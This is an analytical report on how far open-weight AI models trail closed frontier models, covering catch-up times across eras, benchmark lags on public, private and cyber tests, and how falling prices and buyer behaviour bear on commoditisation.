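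Leaders can also read papers and hire their rivals' staff, so these routes don't particularly favour followers. Staff may even move mostly from followers to leaders. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for China's lower cost of living. Distillation does favour followers, since leaders have no stronger public model to copy. Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes up for a large part, but not all, of a tenfold shortage of compute.

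A follower that takes any of these routes still needs RL environments and the compute to use them. MiniMax and Z.ai use more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that finding out what works still takes more compute than training the final model.

### From o1-preview to R1

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. Its announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), gave competitors a useful outline of the method. It disclosed that large-scale RL had taught the model to reason, and that accuracy kept rising with more RL and with more thinking time. It included several examples of the model's reasoning but did not describe the algorithm or the training problems.

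OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning from ordinary users and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took this to mean that OpenAI didn't want other developers to train on the reasoning. Hiding it blocked the easiest form of distillation, but other developers could still see that the method worked. Epoch AI has heard second-hand that Anthropic reproduced reasoning within about two weeks, but Anthropic didn't release a reasoning model until February 2025. A developer can therefore copy a method months before it releases a model that uses it.

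DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model in November 2024 and the full R1, with its weights, on 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI released o1-preview. DeepSeek could move quickly because it already had most of what it needed. Its researchers had published their RL algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview. The usual algorithm trains a second large model to estimate how well an answer is going, and GRPO doesn't need one. DeepSeek also had a strong new base model, V3, which it released in December 2024.

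*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the rest of the training method. The reasoning of R1-Zero, the version trained by RL alone, was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore started R1's training with a few thousand readable examples and then ran RL. Next it collected about 600,000 correct pieces of reasoning from the model, added 200,000 examples of other work such as writing, and fine-tuned V3 on the combined set. A final round of RL covered helpfulness and safety as well as reasoning. RL used about 80,000 problems in maths, programming, science and logic, which is a small collection for a company to assemble.

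It is less clear whether DeepSeek also learned from OpenAI's outputs. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but deny adding such text on purpose in the last phase of pretraining. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face said he couldn't be completely sure, but he thought other groups' attempts to reproduce R1 had made it fairly clear that RL alone can produce very high performance.

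The companies' own results show how close R1 came.

| Test | o1-preview | Full o1 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 44.6% | 74.4% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 73.3% | 77.3% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces, programming contest rating | 1,258 | 1,673 | 2,029 |

DeepSeek and OpenAI tested their models separately, so small differences in scores mean little. But R1 was clearly better than o1-preview at contest mathematics and programming. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations, about a tenth of its speculative figure for o1.

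R1 then made copying easier for other developers. According to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, R1's licence allows them to train new models on the model's outputs. Baidu, a Chinese company that had kept its models closed, cited DeepSeek as a reason for releasing the weights of one of them.

DeepSeek had copied reasoning, but not yet the agentic work that came next. R1 couldn't use a search engine or a calculator. Guo and colleagues had applied little RL to software engineering because checking each attempt took too long, and R1 was not much better than V3 at those tasks. R1 was weak in the skills that would soon bring Anthropic most of its growth. Cloutier and colleagues even say that nobody used it for economically valuable work, though that is surely an exaggeration.

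### Does the closing time really halve?

These results are hard to reconcile with a closing time of 8.5 months. R1 had already passed o1-preview on two of the three tests by January 2025. Raschka, using a different index, also puts R1 130 days behind at its release. That is exactly how long o1-preview had been out, so on that index the reasoning gap closed in 4.3 months.

The choice of tests could explain the difference, since R1 may have done worse on Humanity's Last Exam than on AIME. Or the study may have compared R1 with the full o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December 2024, but counted from the release of o1-preview. R1-0528 closed the gap 5.7 months after the December release. With either correction, open models took about as long to catch up in the reasoning era as in the agentic era, so the catch-up time did not halve a second time.

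The early scaling figure is no more certain. The French company Mistral reported in December 2023 that its open-weight Mixtral 8x7B matched or beat GPT-3.5 on most standard benchmarks, which would make the first closing time about nine months instead of 17. In Cloutier and colleagues' tests, open models caught up later, with Llama 3.1 405B. In the agentic era, the closing time fell from 8.5 months by 44% if Opus 4.5 is counted as the first closed model, but by only 29% if GPT-5.2 is.

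Three eras give only two changes to measure. The study's choices produce closing times of 17, 8.5 and 4.8 months, nearly halving each time, but other defensible choices produce 9, 4.3 and 6 months, with no steady trend. The evidence suggests that followers now catch up faster than in 2023, but it is too limited to predict the next closing time.

Public benchmarks may also overstate the speedup. Cloutier and colleagues warn that developers can build RL environments that closely resemble the test tasks, which raises scores more than it improves real work. If followers do this more than they did in 2023, part of the speedup comes from better test preparation. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models were about four months further behind on private benchmarks than on public ones.

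The study also counts from a model's release, although closed developers finish their models earlier. OpenAI had GPT-4 for 218 days before releasing it, and Anthropic probably finished training Mythos about 114 days before it released Fable 5. Counting from release is reasonable for measuring how fast others copy a product, since they can't study it before then. But it understates the leaders' technical lead in every era, so the delay before release can't by itself explain why the time to close the gap fell.

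### Counting in releases instead of months

Cloutier and colleagues also report how often the leading closed developers released models. The average interval was 213 days in the early scaling era, 120 in the reasoning era and 51 in the agentic era. Dividing the closing time by the interval shows roughly how many releases the leaders made while followers were catching up:

closing time in releases = days needed to match the era's first model / average days between frontier releases

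| Era and starting model | Closing time (days) | Average release interval (days) | Closing time in releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 510 | 213 | 2.4 |
| Reasoning, o1-preview | 258 | 120 | 2.2 |
| Agentic, Opus 4.5 | 146 | 51 | 2.9 |
| Agentic, GPT-5.2 | 183 | 51 | 3.6 |

If the agentic era is counted from Opus 4.5, leaders put out between two and three releases in the time followers take to close the gap, in every era. The number is higher if it is counted from GPT-5.2. Between the first era and the third, the time followers took to close the gap fell by more than two-thirds, but the time between leaders' releases fell by about three-quarters. On these figures, followers are no fewer generations behind than they were in 2024.

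The result is approximate. The 213-day average is exactly half the time between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so it is probably based on two intervals. The 51-day average combines OpenAI and Anthropic. If the earlier averages mostly reflect OpenAI's releases, a single company's interval, about 100 days, would be a fairer measure. The agentic closing time would then be 1.4 to 1.8 releases, a modest improvement. Replacing R1-0528 with the original R1 would cut the reasoning figure to 1.1, and the later figures would then show followers losing ground.

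Releases also vary in size, and companies that release more often may improve their models less each time. As a rough check, the frontier rose on Epoch AI's capability index by 6 points a year before reasoning models and 14 afterwards. At those rates, it moved about 8 points during the first closing time, 10 during the second, and 6 to 7 during the third. By this measure, followers have come somewhat closer, but the change is much smaller than the more than threefold drop in closing time measured in months.

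These calculations concern the first model of an era. The best evidence that followers can also catch the current leader is Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced 37 days after Anthropic launched Fable 5. If K3 did beat Fable 5 on the study's agentic tests, it caught the leader in less than the average time between releases, though it still trailed on Epoch AI's broader index.

The leaders may also have had better models that they hadn't yet released. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI were holding back Fable 5.1 and GPT-6, partly because of legal uncertainty about releasing models with dangerous abilities. That explanation was a guess, but both models were out by the end of September. A follower can therefore match the best public models for a few weeks while still trailing the leaders' unreleased ones.

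### If a new era begins soon

The reasoning era began about 18 months after GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the agentic era began 14 months after that. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, finds that the topics people want to benchmark change about as often, every 12 to 18 months. A similar interval would put the next era between late 2026 and the spring of 2027, though two intervals are a weak basis for a date.

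Suppose a closed developer introduces a new method in January 2027. If followers again need five months, they will match its first model in June. By then, at the agentic era's pace, the leading companies will have released about three more. The score gap would open suddenly on the new tests and then narrow, while open and closed models might stay level on the older tests.

If the closing time does halve with each era, it will be two or three months in the next era and less than two in the one after. It can't keep halving for long. Epoch AI points out that a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still have to train a model, which might take three months. DeepSeek shortened that step because reasoning needed only a fairly small RL stage on top of a base model it already had. A method that requires a new pretraining run would take longer to copy.

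How quickly open models copy a method also depends on what their developers need besides knowledge of how it works. Reasoning was easy to copy because maths and programming problems with checkable answers were already available. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed developers will gain their first clear technical advantage by training agents on feedback from people using products such as Claude Code. A competitor could understand this method but have too few users to copy it.

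Continual learning, in which a model keeps improving from its work after release, could create a similar advantage. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, an interview with SemiAnalysis's founder, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) lists it among the factors that could concentrate the industry in a few companies. Another is AI that improves AI, since the company with the best model would have the most help in building the next one. In either case, being ahead would help a company stay ahead, which was much less true of reasoning in 2024.

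### If no new era begins

The end of the early scaling era suggests that open models would catch up during a long pause. OpenAI designed GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o mainly to make GPT-4 cheaper and faster, so the frontier rose little on that era's tests. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 on the composite and GPT-4o scored 95.5. Cloutier and colleagues count this as a match, although V3 was still slightly behind. By that standard, open models caught up with the era's last leader as well as its first.

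V3 nearly tied GPT-4o only on the old tests. Three months earlier, OpenAI had released o1-preview, which reasoned better than GPT-4o. Open models could stay level with the frontier only if the agentic era ended and no new training method followed it.

Users' votes show a similar cycle. Tunguz (2026) finds that open and closed models had similar ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two anonymous answers, for nearly a year after R1, until GPT-5.2 and later Fable 5 moved ahead. This suggests the cycle doesn't come only from the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose. But Arena votes mostly reflect what people like in a chat, so they may miss the rapid progress closed developers were making on agents during that year.

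A pause would also help open models only if their developers could keep paying for training. Interconnects expects Chinese open-weight companies to run into funding difficulties first, possibly before the end of 2026, and their models to show the effect three to nine months later. A company that can no longer afford the experiments needed to copy a method will fall behind even if the method has been public for a year.

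## How far behind are open models, and is the lag shrinking?

In 2026, open-weight models trailed the best closed models by roughly three to ten months, depending on the test. The lag is longer on tests with private questions than on public ones. It has grown and shrunk several times since 2023, and the evidence doesn't show that it is shrinking toward zero.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Epoch AI and Raschka use scales that combine many benchmarks. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, adds private tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only cyber tasks, such as breaking into simulated networks. So does one measurement in *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's dated list of findings. Mozilla compares the length of tasks that models can complete, and a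 study of 17 benchmarks separates public tests from private ones.

| Source | Date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | ECI scores, average over the period | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | ECI scores, average over the period | 4 months |
| Study of 17 benchmarks | 2026 | Dates on which models first passed set scores | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
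| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro on public and private tests | About 8 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber tasks | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Trends in METR's time horizons | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber tasks | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Scores on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 93 days |

### A lag that grows every day

Researchers need a common scale to compare models released years apart, because few of them have been tested on the same benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which describes the method behind the ECI, estimates every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty together. CAISI does something similar with item response theory, a method developed for human exams. In its version, a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)). The probability is 50%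 when ability equals difficulty and 73% when ability is one unit higher.

For each day in the period, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model and finds the latest date on which it would have matched the frontier. It re-estimates the whole scale many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counts the open model as matching an older closed model if it scores higher in at least 5% of the samples. The four-month figure is the average lag over 148 days.

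Kimi K2.6 shows how much the daily lag varies. It scored 151.6 when Moonshot released it on 20 April 2026, and Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier. No open-weight model with a higher score appeared by 28 May, when the period ended, so by then K2.6 was more than six months behind. (These counts ignore near-ties, so they are longer than Epoch AI's own.)

The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, and then it drops. Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and that the same model, unchanged, was 93 days behind on 3 December.

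A list of lags at release therefore makes open models look closer than they are on a typical day. The average lag while a model leads the open field is:

average lag = lag at release + half the time until the next open-weight record

Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release. If its weights came out on 27 July as planned, and no open model beat it before K3.1 Pro arrived 100 days later, its average lag was 145 days, or almost five months.

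Raschka's release lags show no steady trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in July 2024, and DeepSeek R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025. In 2026, K3 was 95 days behind and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. The newest lag is the shortest, but it is only a week shorter than Llama 3.1 405B's more than two years earlier.

The lag also depends on which open models a person can use. On 3 December, the best American open model was Amazon's Ergo, which left companies that avoid Chinese models 177 days behind the frontier. The lag is longer still for people who run models on their own graphics card. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for such a card matched the frontier's performance within a year.

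### The day the lag was supposed to reach zero

*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) is a half-serious prediction made in June by a founder of the AI company Doubleword. It is based on a chart shared on Twitter that showed open models' lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several hard tests into one score. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the points reached zero on about 3 December 2026.

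Dborin then repeated the exercise on all 18 benchmarks for which Artificial Analysis had data. The average lag stayed almost flat throughout, at just under five months. The lag in coding fell from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most other tests grew moderately. If all 18 benchmarks counted equally throughout, the other 17 lags must have grown by about 0.8 months on average to offset the improvement in coding.

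By Raschka's measure, the lag on 3 December was 93 days, but he used a different index, so his figure doesn't directly test the prediction. Artificial Analysis designed its Progress Index to stay consistent over time, whereas the Intelligence Index changes as new versions introduce new tests.

The lag on the Intelligence Index didn't reach zero either. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that K3.1 Pro scored 55 in October. That was above Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, which all scored 53, but below Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58. Opus 5.5 came out in September, so K3.1 Pro was two to three months behind on this index in early December. The lag was short, as the line predicted, but it hadn't vanished.

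A straight line is a poor model of a lag. If this one continued past zero, open models would reach each new level before any closed model did. That could happen one day, but not through faster copying of methods, because no closed model would be at that level to copy from.

Score gaps measured on a single date are even less stable than lags. Mozilla put the gap on the Intelligence Index at three points on 1 September. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) reports that it had grown to 12 by late October, and that Artificial Analysis expected the release of K3.1 Pro's weights to cut it to three again. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models by 4 December.

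Part of the jump after September may come from a change in the tests. Mozilla used version 4.1.1 of the index, but Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now describes version 5.0.1, which has a different set of nine evaluations. New closed models account for much of the rest. 佘 describes more than two months in which Chinese companies released only smaller, faster models while American companies released one flagship after another. Many people concluded that Chinese models had fallen behind for good. Anyone who checked the gap on 1 September or in the last week of October could just as easily have concluded that open models had caught up.

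### Longer lags on private tests

A developer can prepare its model for a public benchmark, deliberately or by failing to remove the questions from its training data. The study of 17 benchmarks compared nine public tests with eight private ones to look for this effect.

The study measured how long open models took to reach scores that closed models had already reached. On most tests, it set a threshold at every 5%. The lag at each threshold was the time between the first closed model passing it and the first open model passing it. For example, DeepSeek's R1 came out 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview, so the lag was 4.3 months wherever o1-preview was the first closed model to pass a threshold and R1 was the first open one. The study collected about 110 such measurements.

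They dated each lag by the open model's release, which affects the trend. If they had used the closed model's release, a threshold that a closed model passed three months ago would count only if an open model had already passed it too, so every recent lag in the data would be under three months. Slower cases would be missing because no open model had caught up yet, and the lag would seem to shrink even if nothing had changed. Dating lags by the open model's release avoids this problem. The result describes how old gaps were when open models closed them, and doesn't forecast how long today's gaps will last.

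Open models lagged the frontier by eight to ten months on private tests and four to six months on public ones. Both lags were shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and had grown since. The two sets have no tests in common, so finding the same trend in both is some evidence that it is real.

Several problems could have made the lag on private tests look too long. To keep their questions secret, testers often run open models through outside hosting companies that promise not to store data, and bugs at some of these companies make the models perform slightly worse. The first model to pass a threshold is often one that had a lucky run, which favours closed models if testers try more of them. OpenAI had access to some questions in FrontierMath, one of the private tests, and closed models may also have seen some of the ARC-AGI puzzles.

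Selecting the data also required judgment. Few benchmarks had scores for every important model, so the researchers rejected a measurement if an untested model would probably have passed the threshold first. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of these decisions. The researchers sometimes overruled it, but only to accept measurements it had rejected. Many of the oldest scores came from the models' own developers.

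CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro avoids the hosting problem because CAISI ran the model on servers it rented itself. It first reproduced DeepSeek's result on a science test to check that its setup worked, and it committed to its benchmarks before seeing any results. On these benchmarks, V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, it looked about as good as models only two months older.

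These are some of the scores behind CAISI's figure:

| Test | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, science | Public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025, mathematics | Public | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software | Public | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond, cyber | Public | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench, software | Private | 44% | 60% | 78% |
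| ARC-AGI-2, visual puzzles | Partly private | 46% | 63% | 79% |

V4 Pro nearly ties with Opus 4.6 on the first three tests and falls well behind on the last three. Secrecy can't fully explain this, because CTF-Archive-Diamond is public and shows one of the widest gaps. That test is also much harder than the first three, where the best models have little room left to improve. The longer lag on private tests may therefore reflect harder or less familiar tasks as well as preparation for public ones. The 17-benchmark study couldn't fully separate these causes either, because all the tests it classed as reasoning were private.

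CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the lag at six months, down from eight, because GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched the six-months-older GPT-5.2. But the drop may not be progress, because CAISI left ARC-AGI-2, on which open models had done badly, out of this evaluation. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and V4 Pro 43.8%, a difference well within the margin of error. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%, although Z.ai had described GLM-5.2 as between Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding.

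Open models lag by a similar amount on a test of visual reasoning. Epoch AI showed models photographs of half-built IKEA furniture and asked about the assembly. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open models were about seven months behind.

### The evidence from cyber tests

Security agencies follow the lag in cyber capabilities closely because it limits how long defenders have to prepare. The developer of a closed model can monitor its users and block attackers, but no one can withdraw an open model after its release, and anyone can remove its safeguards.

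AISI has the best evidence that the lag is shrinking, because it has tested both open and closed models since 2023. On 70 of its shorter tasks, which each test a single skill such as finding a flaw in a program, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In AISI's internal tests, open models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind.

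The lag was longer on simulated attacks that require many steps. One has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. But the result fits the argument that small differences in reliability matter more as tasks get longer.

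Other measurements are close to AISI's. The security group Lyptus Research found that open models were 5.7 months behind in the length of cyber task they could handle, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. In October, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a version of the ECI that uses only cyber tests.

Epoch AI's figure is at the top of AISI's range or just below it, possibly because closed models improved sharply. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest gains AISI had seen. AISI warned in July that its four-to-seven-month result didn't show whether open models could repeat those gains. A joint test by the two governments that month, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), found that Kimi K3 performed significantly worse than the newest closed models. The lag on cyber tasks seems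 to have shrunk between 2025 and mid-2026, but it isn't clear that it has shrunk since.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the lag for AI in general at four to eight months and says the gap has narrowed over two years. That conclusion relies on other organisations' data, so it isn't independent confirmation.

### Mozilla's case for convergence

Mozilla's September 2026 report makes the most optimistic case for open models. It says they have caught up on capability and price, and its analysis of METR's time horizons suggests they are improving faster than closed models. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models.

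If both rates continued, open models would catch up with closed models in about 11 months, in the summer of 2027, and then take the lead. Closed models are currently ahead by a factor of 1.74, or 0.8 of a doubling, and open models would close about 0.075 of a doubling (1/3.9 − 1/5.5) each month.

That date is very sensitive to the closed models' doubling time. The table changes only that doubling time and keeps Mozilla's figures for the lag (4.4 months) and the open models' doubling time (3.9 months).

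| Closed models' doubling time | Closed models' advantage in task length today | Time until open models draw level |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 1.74 times | 11 months |
| 5.0 months | 1.84 times | 16 months |
| 4.5 months | 1.97 times | 29 months |
| 4.0 months | 2.14 times | 14 years |

Closed models were probably improving faster than Mozilla's fit suggests. The longest time horizon it includes for a closed model is about 12 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6 from February, but METR had already estimated 16 hours or more for Mythos Preview, from April. The 12-hour figure is also uncertain, since METR's range ran from 5 to 66 hours. Mozilla describes the calculation as a simplified reproduction.

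The fit also implies that open models were about nine months behind a year earlier, whereas Epoch AI found an average lag of three months for the period up to October 2025. METR's own data are closer to nine months. METR estimated that Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from November 2025, could handle tasks of about an hour, roughly as long as Claude 3.7 Sonnet could more than eight months before. On time horizon, open models may therefore have started much further behind and caught up quickly. But if an outside host ran the Kimi model badly, the estimate of where open models started would be too low, and they would seem to have caught up faster than they did.

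Mozilla makes the open-source Firefox browser and argues for open AI. In the report's introduction, Mozilla's chief technology officer compares the present contest with its campaign to stop one company from controlling access to the web. The report does list several weak points in its case. It gives Claude Fable 5 a lead of 92 Elo points over Kimi K3 in professional office work, which under the usual Elo formula means evaluators would prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time. In a test of finding several facts in a million-token text, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 41%.

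### Has the frontier sped up?

A short lag can still mean a large score gap if the frontier is moving fast. The table compares the best closed and open models on five dates, using Epoch AI's scores from May 2026.

| Date | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Score gap (ECI points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2023 | GPT-4, 126.0 | Stable Beluga 2, 116.4 | 9.6 |
| 1 January 2025 | o1, 142.8 | DeepSeek V3, 133.1 | 9.7 |
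| 1 September 2025 | GPT-5, 150.0 | Qwen3-235B, 145.8 | 4.2 |
| 1 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 154.2 | DeepSeek V3.2, 146.5 | 7.7 |
| 1 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 159.4 | Kimi K2.6, 151.6 | 7.8 |

The gap more than halved during 2025 and then almost doubled. Mozilla put it at five points on 1 September 2026, after Kimi K3 came out. Each estimate has a margin of error of several points, so small differences mean little. A forecaster who looked only at 2025 would have expected the gap to close within months.

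Frontier progress sped up sharply in 2024. GPT-4 led the ECI for longer than any other model has, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months after GPT-4, scored only four points higher. The frontier gained 7.2 points in the eight months from o1 to GPT-5, or about 11 points a year, and 9.4 points in the eight and a half months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro, or about 13 points a year. The ECI therefore shows no slowdown between the end of 2024 and April 2026, and progress may have sped up slightly.

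Between 1 September 2025 and 1 May 2026, the best score among open models rose by 5.8 points and the best score among closed models rose by 9.4, so the gap grew by 3.6 points.

Dividing Epoch AI's average gap by its average lag overstates the frontier's speed because of near-ties. The result is 2.3 points a month up to October 2025 (seven points over three months) and 2.0 in early 2026 (eight points over four), but the frontier rose by only about 0.8 points a month between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The drop from 2.3 to 2.0 is therefore weak evidence that the frontier slowed down.

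The two gaps aren't strictly comparable either, because Epoch AI revised the scale between October 2025 and May 2026. The revision raised o3's score from about 144 to 147 and cut the gap between o3 and GPT-5 from about six points to less than three, although neither model had changed.

Assuming that the frontier advances 1.2 points a month, close to the recent trend, gives more sensible results. At that rate, an eight-point gap is almost seven months of progress, close to the six months Epoch AI finds when it requires the open model to score higher. The five-point gap of September 2026 is a little over four months, so Kimi K3 probably shortened the lag, at least for a while.

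When Epoch AI launched the index, it estimated that five ECI points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon. By that estimate, the September gap would mean that the best closed model could handle tasks about twice as long as the best open one could, and the eight-point gap from earlier in the year would mean three times as long. The conversion is rough, but it suggests a larger difference than Mozilla's 1.74.

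On Raschka's index, Claude Fable 5 reached at least 323 points in June 2026, Fable 5.1 reached at least 337 about 12 weeks later, and Fable 5.2 led with 368 on 3 December. If the first two scores were close to those minimums, the frontier gained about five points a month over the summer and ten a month in the autumn. K3.1 Pro's 93-day lag left it 31 points behind. At the summer's pace, the same lag would have left it only about 15 points behind. The faster gain in the autumn explains how open models could be unusually close in time and still far behind in score. One strong release can produce a jump like this, so it is too soon to call it a lasting acceleration.

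### Models that stay inside the company

All these lags start at a closed model's release. Epoch AI says its four-month figure may be too low, partly because it doesn't count unreleased models.

Judging by Anthropic's loss figures, the company took about three months to release a model, Fable 5.2, as good as the one it had internally in August 2026. Adding those three months to Raschka's 93 days puts open models about six months behind what Anthropic had trained. This estimate is rough because the August model may not have finished its later training stages, which loss doesn't capture.

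Open-weight developers also have unpublished models, but the delay before release seems shorter. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own service 12 days before it released the weights. Counting from that date would cut the lag at release from 64 days to 52.

If leading companies start to hold models back for longer, the published lag, which is measured from a closed model's public release, will shrink even if open developers haven't improved. Suppose open models match a closed model eight months after its developer finishes it. The published lag is six months if the developer waits two months to release the model, but only three if security concerns make it wait five. A shrinking published lag is therefore good evidence that open developers are catching up only if the leaders' release delays have stayed about the same.

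## Would equal capability make AI models a commodity?

Equal capability would push prices down but probably wouldn't be enough to make AI models a commodity. Many buyers already pay several times more for closed models than for open-weight models with similar scores. A trailing model can also hold down the leader's price without selling much, because the leader's customers could switch to it.

### The falling price of a fixed score

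*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. Both models are closed, so the cheapest supplier of an old ability need not be an open-weight developer.

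Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that prices fell five- to tenfold a year. Mozilla estimates that the price of the cheapest GPT-4-class model fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or about threefold a year. The estimates use different tests and prices, but all show that the abilities of models from a few years ago have become very cheap.

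A product's price can fall without the product becoming a commodity. Better chips and algorithms also lower costs, so even a monopolist could cut its prices and keep its margin. The rate of decline is more telling, as the cost of a newly reached score falls by 66% a quarter at first and by 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until competition and better technology remove it. If so, each level of ability becomes a commodity in turn while the newest level stays expensive.

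As AI prices fell, customers seem to have spent the savings on better models. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can send requests to hundreds of models. Over two years, the lowest price for GPT-4-level ability fell about a thousandfold, yet throughout 2025 buyers still paid about $1 per million input tokens on average.

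### Who sells the best model for the money?

Demirer and colleagues also found that open-weight models cost almost 90% less per token than closed models with the same score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. A 2026 follow-up by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis gives the same figure. Village's *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026) seems to contradict this. It reports that an open-weight model was the best buy at 3% of budgets at the end of October 2026, down from 41% in June.

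Village sells data and research tools and uses the analysis to promote its own index of models, but it explains its method. For each task, it set 201 budgets, from 1% of the cost of using GPT-5 at high effort to three times that cost, and found the most capable model available within each. The budgets are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so the step from 1 cent to 2 cents counts as much as the step from $1 to $2.

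This method exaggerates small differences because it counts only the highest-scoring model at each budget. It also ignores how many people buy at that budget. Widening the range to between 0.3% and ten times GPT-5's cost raises the open-weight share to 16%. Village used the prices of hosted services, although some companies can run open-weight models more cheaply on their own hardware. The date also put open models at a disadvantage, because Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro four days later.

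The fall to 3% is still informative because Village used the same method for earlier dates. The open-weight share was 7% in mid-2025, 52% in September 2025 and 26% in March 2026. It rose when a developer, usually DeepSeek, released a strong, cheap open model, and fell by about half or more within a quarter as closed developers released cheaper models. In the autumn of 2026, most of the budgets that had been going to open models moved to OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra.

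The two findings are compatible. Demirer and colleagues compared typical prices per token in December 2025, when many closed models were expensive. Village compared only the best offers and counted the cost of a whole task. A model with cheap tokens can still be expensive to use if it needs many more of them to finish a task.

Village suggests that closed developers can train small models on the outputs of their own best ones, which their terms generally forbid competitors from doing. Anthropic released the cheap Claude Haiku 5.5 two weeks after Claude Opus 5.5. Tabarrok (2026) likewise argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models threaten the leading companies less than people think, because those companies' own models are quickly getting cheaper at any given level of performance.

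### Why buyers pay more for similar scores

If buyers cared only about price and test scores, open-weight models would have had far more of the market in 2025. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) examined OpenRouter's traffic from May to September 2025. Open models cost about a sixth as much per token as closed models and averaged about 90% of the closed models' score on GPQA, but they handled only 21% of the tokens and brought in 4% of the revenue. In one week in September, Anthropic's models earned $2.7 million through the site, while models from DeepSeek, the highest-earning open developer, earned $76,000.

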